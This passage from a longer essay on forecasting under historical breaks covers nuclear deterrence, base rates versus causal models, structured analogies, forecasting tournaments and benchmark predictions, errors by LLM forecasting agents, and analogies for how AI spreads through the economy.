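Specialists in nuclear weapons did best. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9 per cent to those that did not. Specialists in border disputes did no better than other well-educated people. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than anyone understands why borders change. That fits the idea that old knowledge stays useful longest where the causes are stable, but the evidence is limited because only three countries changed their nuclear status, the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly.

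Technology is a harder test. In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright later asked eight experts to judge the list. They rated about 45 per cent of the forecasts as accurate. Kahn and Wiener were right that businesses would use computers widely and that satellites would broadcast directly to homes, but wrong that people would hibernate for months or use nuclear explosives for mining.

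Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Muehlhauser thinks they expected about that share to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident, though he allows that they may have meant something weaker. He also points out that nobody else forecast the same hundred innovations at the time, so it is hard to tell whether 45 per cent was a good result.

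Forecasts of military technology seem to have done much better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s, nearly all for the year 2020. One was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast between 0 and 1, and the average was 0.76.

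This figure depends heavily on how the forecasts were scored. A technology counted as available if anyone in the world had built and successfully tested it, offered it for sale or used it in the field, even experimentally. Such forecasts are easier to get right when the deadline is further away, because there is more time for somebody to succeed. Fye and colleagues, whose results Kott and Perconti report, instead counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened close to the predicted year. By that test, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer-range ones did. A forecaster may therefore know what engineers will eventually build and still have little idea when. Kott and Perconti also left out vague predictions, removed the forecasters' caveats and did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed.

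Both sets of forecasts were much more accurate about information than about physical things. Albright found that about 80 per cent of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communications came true, compared with less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found averages of 0.87 for technologies such as sensors and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for vehicles, weapons and armour. Albright attributes the success in computing to a reliable trend that forecasters could extend, since computing power was already growing steadily and becoming cheaper in 1967. If he is right, a trend can be a good guide for thirty years even in a fast-changing field, provided that the causes of the trend persist.

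### What nuclear weapons changed

The atomic bomb is a good example of how unevenly a break affects old evidence. Within a year of Hiroshima, the American strategist Bernard Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, tried to work out which lessons of earlier wars still applied. He thought the bomb's main effect was to concentrate violence in time. Destroying a city with ordinary bombs took the concentrated efforts of a great air force, but a few aircraft could now do it with atomic bombs. The record of earlier bombing therefore lost, in a day, most of its value as evidence of how large a force was needed to destroy a city.

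Brodie then considered what would happen once other countries had the bomb, which he expected soon. If an attacker had to fear retaliation, even victory would bring it more destruction than any defeated nation had ever suffered. A good chance of retaliation, even without certainty, would make a war not worth starting. He wrote that the main purpose of the American military had been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

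He took the case for a sudden threshold very seriously. He wrote that commanders must be ready to dismiss their experience of the recent war as "possibly irrelevant", even though they had fought it brilliantly. He reminded them that the French General Staff had failed to adjust to the kind of warfare it met in 1940.

Yet Brodie still used old evidence. The recent war had shown that a weaker air force could usually get past an enemy's defences if it accepted heavy losses, and he thought this would also be true of aircraft carrying atomic bombs. He noted that no country had been attacked during apparently profound peace in at least a century and a half, and concluded that the victim of an atomic attack would know who had launched it. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk (2014) quotes, he gives people's long record of resisting dramatic changes in behaviour as a reason to doubt that the bomb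 must end either war or mankind.

His claim about the purpose of armed forces was right about wars between the great powers but wrong about most others. He wrote that the military could have "almost no other useful purpose" than to avert wars, but American troops were fighting in Korea four years later, and afterwards in Vietnam and Iraq. *The Absolute Weapon*, which included his essay, had allowed for part of this. According to a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2012), the bomb might deter attacks on great powers "without preventing the political crises out of which wars generally develop".

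Conventional wars continued in familiar ways. Iran and Iraq fought from trenches in the 1980s, and so have Russia and Ukraine since 2022, with artillery and the supply of shells and soldiers as important as they were in 1916. By 2022, nine of the forty border changes and secessions on Tetlock and colleagues' list had happened, several of them through war. But older wars are a much poorer guide to which other countries will join in. In 1914, a war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia drew in four more great powers within about a week. The United States and its allies have sent Ukraine many weapons but kept their own armies out of the fighting, partly because Russia has nuclear weapons.

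Weapons other than the bomb also kept improving at much the same rate after 1945. In War on the Rocks' *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, Kott measures how much energy soldiers, guns and tanks could direct at a target in a given time for each kilogram of their own weight. This doubled about every 60 years from 1300 until the 1830s, and about every 15 years from then until 2015, with no change in the rate in 1945. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend from 1830 to 2015 would have expected an eightfold improvement, but the later rate implies about 5,000-fold. For these weapons, the important break came with industrialisation, more than a century before the bomb. Kott's formula is empirical, though. He chose it because it puts very different weapons on one curve, which partly explains why the trend is so smooth.

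### Is the long peace a real break?

The great powers have not fought one another on the scale of the world wars since 1945, a period the historian John Lewis Gaddis named the long peace in 1986. Nuclear weapons may have ended an old pattern, or the peace may be a lucky run. The survival formula gives a rough estimate of how lucky. Suppose that before 1945 a war on the scale of the Napoleonic Wars or the world wars had a 2 per cent chance of beginning each year. If nothing had changed, the chance of 81 years without one would be about 19 per cent, which is not especially surprising. If the old yearly risk was 4 per cent, the chance of 81 years without such a war would also be about 4 per cent, and a real change would look much more likely.

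The answer therefore depends on which wars belong in the reference class. Including smaller wars between great powers, such as the Crimean War, raises the estimated risk of war in the earlier period and makes the later peace look more remarkable. But a forecaster who includes them should probably include the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other, and this moves the start of the peace to 1953. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset analysed wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that the relative calm after 1945 could have arisen by chance. He estimated that the calm would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend.

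Because large wars are rare, such tests need a very long record and could easily miss a real break for a century. Someone with a convincing causal argument need not wait that long. Brodie had one before the long peace began, and the caution of nuclear-armed governments in later crises fits it well. But the political scientist John Mueller has argued that the memory of the Second World War and general satisfaction with the order that followed it would have kept the peace without the bomb. Brodie's essay includes an observation that counts against this view, which is that people in the 1930s probably felt a deeper revulsion against war than in any earlier period, and war still came.

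The calm does not show how small the risk has been. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5 per cent or a billion times smaller. Even at 5 per cent, the world had a 28 per cent chance of avoiding one for those 25 years. And if fear of the bomb has kept the peace, a war that began despite that fear could be far deadlier than any before. The record from before 1945 may then overstate how often great powers will go to war and greatly understate how many people such a war would kill.

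## How forecasters weigh analogy against new information

A government planning for war today has to combine the record of past wars, most of which were fought before nuclear weapons existed, with facts about those weapons. Other forecasters face the same task whenever they have both a base rate and new information. The arithmetic for combining the two is simple, but several of the inputs are matters of judgement.

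### One forecast from start to finish

Suppose a shipping company wants to know whether dockworkers at a port will strike during this year's wage talks. It has records of 400 earlier rounds of talks at similar ports, and 20 of them ended in a strike, so the base rate is 5 per cent.

The company then learns that the union has called a strike ballot. Unions called a ballot in 12 of the 20 rounds that ended in a strike (60 per cent) and in 38 of the 380 that did not (10 per cent). Ballots were therefore six times as common in rounds that ended in a strike. Of the 50 rounds with a ballot, 12 ended in a strike, so the forecast rises to 24 per cent.

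Few forecasters have such complete records. Without them, they can reach the same answer with Bayes' rule, using the odds of an event (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't):

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

(5/95) × 6 = 30/95

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. Odds of 30 to 95 are the same as a probability of 30/125, or 24 per cent.

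But the port has also announced that it will replace most of its crane drivers with automatic cranes. No union in the 400 earlier rounds faced such a threat, so the cranes may be a decisive factor. The forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the old record no longer applies. In that case, a causal model that considers the jobs at risk, the union's savings and the ballot puts the chance of a strike at 50 per cent. The forecast is then a mixture:

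0.7 × 24% + 0.3 × 50% ≈ 32%

The counts are the only facts in this forecast. The forecaster decided which ports were similar enough to include, and nobody has tested the causal model at a port with automatic cranes. The 30 per cent weight given to that model is almost entirely judgement. If the weight were 60 per cent, the forecast would be 40 per cent. If the weight stayed at 30 per cent but the model gave 80 per cent instead of 50, the forecast would be 41 per cent.

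Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. If a newspaper reports the ballot and the forecaster multiplies the odds by six again, the forecast rises from 24 to 65 per cent, although the report adds no new evidence.

News can also change the chance that the old record still applies, which is easy to forget. The record gave a ballot a 12.5 per cent chance (50 in 400). If the causal model also makes ballots six times likelier before a strike, its chances before the ballot would have been 14 per cent for a strike and 17 per cent for a ballot. The ballot fits the causal model slightly better than the record. If the forecaster gave the causal model a 30 per cent chance of being right before hearing about the ballot, they should now raise that to 37 per cent, which brings the forecast of a strike to 34 per cent. The correction is small here, but it can be large after a run of surprises.

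### Using the cases that experts remember

Forecasters often have no file of 400 cases and rely on whatever experts can remember. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, tested how well experts forecast with no other help. They described eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and nations preparing for war. All were obscure or disguised so that few people would recognise them. For each conflict, participants chose from a list of three to six possible decisions. Guessing at random would have been right 28 per cent of the time.

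Averaged over the eight conflicts, the experts were right 32 per cent of the time and students 29 per cent. Experts with at least five years' experience of managing conflicts did slightly worse than those with less. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that 28 per cent of the experts' high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41 per cent of their low-confidence ones.

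Green and Armstrong also asked some students to imagine 100 similar situations and estimate how many would end in each way. This resembles the outside view, but the students had no actual cases to count. They were right 33 per cent of the time, the same as students who picked the decision they thought most likely. Kahneman's question to Fox about other textbook teams was useful because Fox knew of real teams he could use for comparison.

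Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, proposed a procedure for making better use of the analogies experts remember. Each expert lists analogies, rates how similar each one is to the current case, and matches its outcome to a possible outcome of that case. An administrator then turns the ratings into a forecast. According to the textbook section *Forecasting by analogy*, the experts should also list similarities and differences, and the administrator should follow a set rule.

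The rule for combining analogies can decide the forecast. Suppose an expert forecasting a port dispute remembers three earlier ones. One ended in a strike, and she rates its similarity to the current dispute at 8 out of 10. The other two ended in settlements, and she rates them at 5 and 4. Following the closest analogy gives a forecast of a strike, while adding up the ratings favors a settlement by 9 to 8. An administrator who chose the rule after seeing the ratings could get either forecast.

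Forecasts made with structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time in eight conflicts, compared with 32 per cent for unaided experts, who apparently forecast the same conflicts. Accuracy reached 60 per cent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. These experts may have been better forecasters anyway, but years in the field had not made the unaided experts more accurate, so knowledge of a particular similar dispute is a more likely explanation.

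In a later test, *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (2014), Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues asked 55 experts about two government schemes, one subsidising laptops for students and the other teaching parents about internet safety. Analogies improved accuracy over unaided judgement by 8.4 per cent, a smaller gain than in the earlier test. The experts made the final forecast themselves and remembered only about one analogy each on average, which may explain the difference.

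Group methods did better. Ten experts answered anonymously in two rounds, saw a summary of the group's forecasts between rounds, and improved on unaided judgement by 27 per cent. But they were already more accurate on four of the five questions in the first round, before seeing anyone else's answers. Five other experts met in a restaurant, compared their analogies and agreed on a forecast, an improvement of 54.4 per cent. That improvement is impressive, but it comes from one meeting, and Green and Armstrong had found that collaboration did not help.

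In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami cite an average 40 per cent reduction in error across ten comparisons of structured analogies with other forecasts. They also tested the method on a disguised space mission and found that analogies improved forecasts, and that sharing them in a group improved forecasts further. Analogies fairly consistently improve forecasts, but the size of the improvement varies a great deal.

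These tests are weaker evidence about how to forecast after a break with the past, because nurses and football players who want more money behave much as earlier strikers did, so old disputes are still informative. A single similarity rating can hide a decisive difference. An expert might rate an old port dispute 8 out of 10 for similarity because it had the same union, the same employer and a similar pay claim, even though jobs are at risk in the new dispute and none were in the old one. Forecasters would be safer asking separately whether any difference breaks the connection between the old case and its outcome, as Bartha's account of analogy requires.

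### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, on subjects where the past might mislead. Of the 169 participants, some were experts on a relevant subject, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. They answered 172 questions related to threats to humanity, and the outcomes of 38 were known by mid-2025.

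The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the outcomes on three standard AI tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
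| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. The results would then be about 65 times more likely under the experts' forecasts. But all four depended on rapid progress in the same kind of AI system, so treating them as independent counts much of the evidence more than once. If they amount to a single surprise, that figure falls to about 2.5.

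Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

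The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. The tournament therefore doesn't support a general rule that people trust the past too much or too little. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the formulas did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A formula with the best average accuracy can still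 fail on the questions where change is fastest. For example, a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong about AI test scores.

The superforecasters may have underestimated AI partly because they expected too little growth in what drives it, such as spending. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with estimates from specialists who track AI. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by about 6 to 11 per cent a year, while the specialists' range was 34 to 91 per cent. Growth of 6 to 11 per cent would be normal for an established industry, though the superforecasters may not have based their forecasts on one.

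Forecasters had a long record of pandemics to start from. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* puts the base rate for severe natural plagues at about 25 per cent a century, or 20 per cent between the tournament and 2100. It points out that medicine was much worse in most of the centuries on record, which is a reason to lower the forecast. Genetically engineered diseases are a reason to raise it, and the record contains none. Forecasters can't work out the size of either adjustment from the base rate.

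### Forecasting AI one year ahead

People forecast AI progress more accurately when they looked only a year ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed a survey by the website AI Digest in which 421 people forecast how far AI would progress by the end of 2025. Most participants had some experience in AI, and half of all participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

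| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55–72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
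| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the starting values are ranges because a new OpenAI model, o3, had raised the best scores.

Respondents' largest error in forecasting a test score was on Cybench. Few of those who explained their forecasts had extended the existing trend. Some stressed how hard the tasks were, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest that their systems were dangerous. Extending the trend would have produced a better forecast, though this causal reasoning was plausible. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents had good reasons to expect fast progress, such as the effort companies put into that test, but their forecasts were too high.

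The error on revenue was much larger. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. The starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, was also out of date. The rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, and tripling this gives $19.2 billion. Using the year-end figure and assuming it would triple would therefore have reduced the $14.4 billion error by only $3.2 billion. Most of the error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

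The survey does not show that its respondents were better forecasters than the tournament's participants. The respondents were forecasting one year ahead instead of nearly three, and had seen two more years of progress, including the release of ChatGPT a month after the tournament ended. They had also chosen to answer a survey about AI, which people who expect fast progress may be more willing to do. Respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

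### When the same evidence leaves people apart

The tournament's participants were meant to persuade one another, but the superforecasters and AI experts did not converge on the risk from AI after months of debate. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about that risk. The concerned group, all experts on relevant subjects, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

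Together they looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would, on average, change their beliefs the most. A likelier event with a smaller effect can be a better crux than an unlikely event with a large one. Suppose someone's estimate is 20 per cent, and an event with a 1 per cent chance of happening would raise it to 80 per cent. Learning whether that event happens would move the estimate by 1.2 percentage points on average. An event with a 10 per cent chance that would raise the estimate to 38 per cent would move it by 3.6 points on average.

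Under Bayes' rule, a few such answers may not end the disagreement. Suppose both groups see evidence that they agree is six times likelier if a catastrophe is coming. The concerned group would go from 20 to 60 per cent, and the sceptics from 0.12 to 0.7 per cent. Three independent pieces of such evidence would bring the sceptics to about 21 per cent, near where the concerned group started, and the concerned group to 98 per cent.

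A mixture like the one for the port helps show where forecasters disagree. If a sceptic accepts that a causal model would give a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe when the historical record doesn't apply, then even a 1 per cent chance that the record doesn't apply adds 0.4 percentage points. That is more than three times the sceptics' forecast of 0.12 per cent. Someone who forecasts 0.12 per cent must therefore either be almost certain that the record applies or reject the causal model. Evidence about how AI works could change the mind of someone who doubts the model, but it would have much less effect on someone who is certain that the record applies.

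Among the tournament's participants, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks. So even if that accuracy shows whose judgement to trust, it does little to favour one view of those risks over another.

### AI forecasters and broken patterns

The AI systems that companies now use as forecasters can also rely too heavily on the past. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes three failures by forecasting agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model (an AI system trained on text). Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6.

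In one case, the agent had to forecast whether the EU would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The EU had done so in February, April, July and September, and the agent gave a 95 per cent chance of another amendment. None came until March 2026. The September package was a comprehensive overhaul timed for a legal deadline in mid-October, and after that the EU had little reason to act again before the new year. The agent had noted the deadline and that the package might reduce the need for further action, but it concluded that going without another amendment would require "an unusual multi-month pause".

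Even without the deadline, 95 per cent was too high. Four amendments give only three gaps, each of about three months or less. If the agent had started with no opinion about how often gaps are that short, the formula for exchangeable cases, (s + 1)/(n + 2), would have given 80 per cent. If it had then allowed a 50 per cent chance that the deadline had ended the pattern, and a 10 per cent chance of an amendment in that case, its forecast would have been 45 per cent.

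Another agent gave a 25 per cent chance that at least 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election, because turnout in the general election had not reached that number since 2001. About 2.2 million voted. The earlier races had been uncompetitive, and the city's closed primaries excluded about 1.4 million voters. In 2025 an independent candidate was seeking their votes, and turnout in the primary had already matched that of recent general elections.

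The third failure involved a much shorter pattern. The Argentine peso had lost 6.5 per cent in five days, and the agent gave an 85 per cent chance that its fall would reach 8 per cent by the end of the year. The incumbent was leading in an election six days away, and a win was likely to strengthen the currency. The incumbent won, and the peso rose by roughly 10 per cent the next day and ended the year only about 5 per cent down.

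FutureSearch found these cases while sorting through failed forecasts. It reports seeing this mistake more often than the opposite one, but gives no count. If a well-calibrated agent gives each of 200 events a 95 per cent chance, about ten will not happen, and many of those will look like broken patterns afterwards. To measure the bias, a researcher would have to collect all the agent's forecasts that a pattern would continue, including the successful ones, and check how often it did.

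*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight recent models as forecasting agents, though it did not measure this particular bias. The models answered 287 questions dated 1 July 2026, with and without a search tool limited to material published before that date. Searching made all eight more accurate. When the researchers traced some of the improved forecasts, they found that models without the tool had extended a trend, while searching had turned up more informative evidence, such as a split vote at a central bank. Extrapolation may therefore partly reflect a lack of information. In the Iran failure, however, the agent had found the relevant information but given it too little weight.

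Models can also give new information too much weight. Wang and colleagues traced a case in which several models relied on a launch date circulating on social media rather than a newer official statement. On questions about a film's opening weekend, the models repeated published forecasts that had all been too high. Searching turned 41 bad forecasts into good ones and 11 good ones into bad ones. On another 76 questions, the average forecast was worse than answering 50 per cent, whether or not the models searched.

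On 54 questions that also had a price on the betting site Polymarket, the best three models were slightly more accurate than the market. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the best models now weigh public evidence about as well as traders do on questions like these. Reading more also seems to help, since models that read more pages per question generally gained more from searching.

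### When to leave a pattern

The best reason to stop relying on a historical pattern is that its cause no longer exists. The EU's deadline is a good example, because a forecaster could have known about it in October without knowing what would happen in December. A new cause outside the range of the historical record is also a good reason if it clearly affects the outcome, as the automatic cranes do.

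Early results can also help forecasters judge whether a historical pattern still holds. If a pattern implies that turnout will exceed some level only one time in twenty, two independent results would both exceed that level by chance only once in 400 pairs. New York's primary was an early result of this kind.

A change in the causes behind a historical pattern is a good reason to rely on it less. Finding some difference between the present and the past is a much weaker reason, and so is finding a more exciting reference class, as in "reference class tennis", where each side of a debate argues from its own preferred comparison. Even when the causes look stable, a forecast for 2050 should rely less on the pattern than one for next year.

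A forecaster who always follows the pattern will usually be right, but will be badly wrong when the causes change, and can't tell from earlier success when that will happen. Abandoning the pattern whenever something looks new catches more of the real breaks but also leads to predictions of many that never happen. The two errors are seldom equally harmful. Suppose the shipping company can avoid the port by paying £100,000 in advance, and a strike would otherwise cost it £400,000. Paying is worthwhile if the chance of a strike is above 25 per cent. The old record alone puts the chance at 24 per cent and the mixture puts it at 32, so the company should pay once it takes the cranes into account.

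The company loses an average of £4,000 if it pays and the old record is right, but £100,000 if it relies on the record and the causal model is right. A 4 per cent chance that the record no longer applies is therefore enough to justify paying. But if a strike would cost only £180,000, paying would not be worthwhile even if the chance of a strike were 50 per cent, so the cranes would not affect the company's decision.

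## Whether AI is a decisive factor

AI may be a decisive factor for some forecasts and not for others, depending partly on whether the historical record contains anything like it. Machines that take over part of people's work have varied enormously since 1800, so forecasters have plenty of evidence about them. They have much less evidence about machines that can carry out research or learn almost any office job, because there have been hardly any.

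In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) admits that it is somewhat odd to use history to understand a radical innovation, since a transformative technology is by definition new. Like many economists, he looks for historical examples anyway, and electricity is one of their favourites.

### How factories took up electricity

By 1990, computers had spread through American business without much visible effect on productivity. David (1990) argued that electricity had gone through a similar delay. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan had introduced the light bulb in 1879, and London and New York had generating stations by 1881. But around 1900 electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half.

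A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. Owners therefore stacked their factories on many floors around the engine, with all the belts running at the same speed (History News Network). When electricity arrived, many owners just replaced the engine with an electric motor. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* dates the important change to the 1920s, when factories began giving each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft (Roots of Progress, *Big tech transitions are slow*). Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considers this more important than the energy that electricity saved, because factories could produce more with the same equipment and labour.

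David attributed most of the delay to existing factories that still worked well enough. Suppose a steam-powered mill has twenty years of use left. A new electric mill costs $100,000 and would earn its owner $4,000 a year more than the old one. Interest on $100,000 at 5 per cent is $5,000 a year, so replacing the old mill early loses money. Once the old mill wears out, the owner has to build a new one anyway and will choose electricity. If mills last forty years and wear out at an even rate, half will still run on steam after twenty years, even if every replacement is electric.

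Owners also had to learn how to run the new factories. Workers had more freedom to set their own pace, so owners had to change how they recruited, trained and paid them, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. The benefits came in the 1920s, when productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year.

David's analogy did fairly well as a forecast. American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, although the boom lasted only about a decade. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* later defended the comparison against sceptics who thought electrification and computerisation had little in common.

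### Why AI might be slow too

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect AI to follow a similar course. They argued this in a 2025 essay and restated it in a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. By "normal" they mean that a long chain of causes separates a new capability from its effects on society. Those effects can still be large, and the essay compares AI to electricity. Companies have to turn the capability into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step takes time, and a better model does not remove the later steps. In a set of slides based on the same work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the effects to unfold over decades.

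Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a capability, from diffusion, which is how much they use it and for what. ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, had been available for almost a year before the guide appeared, but fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11 to 12 per cent in 2024.

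By Bartha's standard, the analogy between electricity and AI holds only if the causes that delayed electricity also apply to AI. Some do. A law firm that can draft contracts in minutes still has to decide who checks them and how to charge for them. But David thought much of electricity's delay came from having to abandon working factories, and a company can try a chatbot without doing that. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can now deploy new capabilities almost instantly, but think this has made diffusion only slightly faster. If David was right about factories, the effect should be larger.

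The delay has also varied between technologies. Steam took about a hundred years to overtake water power in America, while electric motors supplied half of factory power about forty years after the first generating stations. David noted that computers were spreading faster than electric motors had at a comparable stage. A forecaster who expects AI to take forty years because electricity did is therefore ignoring a trend toward shorter delays, though three cases are too few to say how much shorter the next one will be.

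### Weavers and horses

Whether workers can move to new jobs is a separate question from how fast firms adopt a technology. The IMF (2025) gives the example of English hand-loom weavers. Mechanised spinning made yarn plentiful while weaving was still done by hand, so demand for weavers grew and their wages rose. Then power looms took over weaving, and the remaining weavers worked 18-hour days for collapsing pay.

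Workers displaced by machines eventually found other work because machines still left so much for people to do. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the EA Forum, notes that people turned to mental work when machines replaced muscle power, and raises the question of what they would turn to if machines took over mental work too. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* describes a threshold at which AI learns new jobs faster than people can retrain for them. Until then, people who lose one job can move to another, but past that threshold, AI may already be doing the new job by the time they have learned it.

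A reader of the Second Thoughts essay objected that AI does not really retrain, because when a model fails at a task, users usually have to wait for a new one. The reader's father had tried to transcribe handwritten documents with GPT-4o and got gibberish, but Gemini 3 later did it well enough to be useful. This is a good objection to calling today's systems adaptable. But the wait would not help a displaced transcriber much, because the new model arrived sooner than most people could train for another profession.

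In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to the horses that tractors had replaced. Britain had more working horses in 1901 than at the start of the Industrial Revolution, because railways brought more goods for them to carry to and from stations. Engines then took over the short journeys and the farm work. Gregory Clark, whose wage index appeared earlier, observes that there was always a wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Suppose a tractor costs £20 a day and does the work of ten horses. No farmer will pay more than £2 a day for a horse, so if a horse costs £3 a day to keep, the farmer will use the tractor instead.

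Critics reply that horses could do only a few kinds of work, while people can learn new ones. People also own machines, vote, and often prefer to buy some services from other people. Economists add that, because of comparative advantage, people might still have work even if AI did every job better. A computer busy designing drugs could not also answer the telephone, so it might still be worth employing a receptionist.

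However, comparative advantage does not guarantee the receptionist a good wage. Her wage can stay high if computing power stays scarce, because using it to answer telephones is then expensive. If computing power becomes as plentiful as tractors did, her wage might fall below what she needs to live on. Owning machines protects only people with savings, and voting helps only if governments share the gains. The horse analogy therefore holds only if AI is both cheap and able to do nearly every new job. Neither is true yet, and we cannot learn from what happened to horses whether either will be.

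### Forecasting from the difficulty of a task

Economists often estimate AI's effects by starting with what it can do now. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that this works badly more than a few years ahead, and reconstructs an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu as an example. About 20 per cent of American work, measured by wages, consisted of tasks that language models could affect. Automating them would be worth the cost for 23 per cent of those tasks and would make each about 15 per cent cheaper:

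0.20 × 0.23 × 15% ≈ 0.7%

This is the estimated gain in economic output over ten years. But the estimate that AI could affect 20 per cent of work is based on the language models of 2023. If AI could affect 60 per cent of work and half of that were worth automating, the same calculation would give a gain of 4.5 per cent.

Erdil lists earlier forecasts that failed because they extrapolated from what AI could do at the time. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do a task only if a programmer could write rules for it. Machine learning soon removed that limit. Later in the decade, economists described AI as a way to make predictions cheaper, shortly before it began to write essays and computer programs. A 2016 table of what AI could do listed none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, such as programming and answering questions about a text.

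For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil proposes starting from the human brain, which shows that such tasks are possible and roughly how much computing power they need. He thinks developers can already match the brain's computing power and, for most tasks, the data a person learns from, but not its learning methods. He assumes that finding methods as good will take a total amount of computation somewhere between what developers have already used, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, a limit based on how much computation evolution could have done. If each power of ten in that range is equally likely, and total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover three of the fifteen powers, which gives them a 20 per cent chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, but suggests that the true chance is significantly higher because developers can make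 up for worse methods with more computing power.

The calculation's assumptions are clear, but its result depends mostly on the assumption that each power of ten is equally likely, which nothing in biology supports. Erdil also chose his failed extrapolations knowing how they turned out, and does not count causal forecasts that failed, such as Yudkowsky's dismissal of neural networks. His narrower claim, that there is no trend to extend for abilities that do not exist yet, is more convincing. He accepts that extending a trend often works better for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, as it would have for cybersecurity in the AI Digest survey.

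### Capability and adoption in 2026

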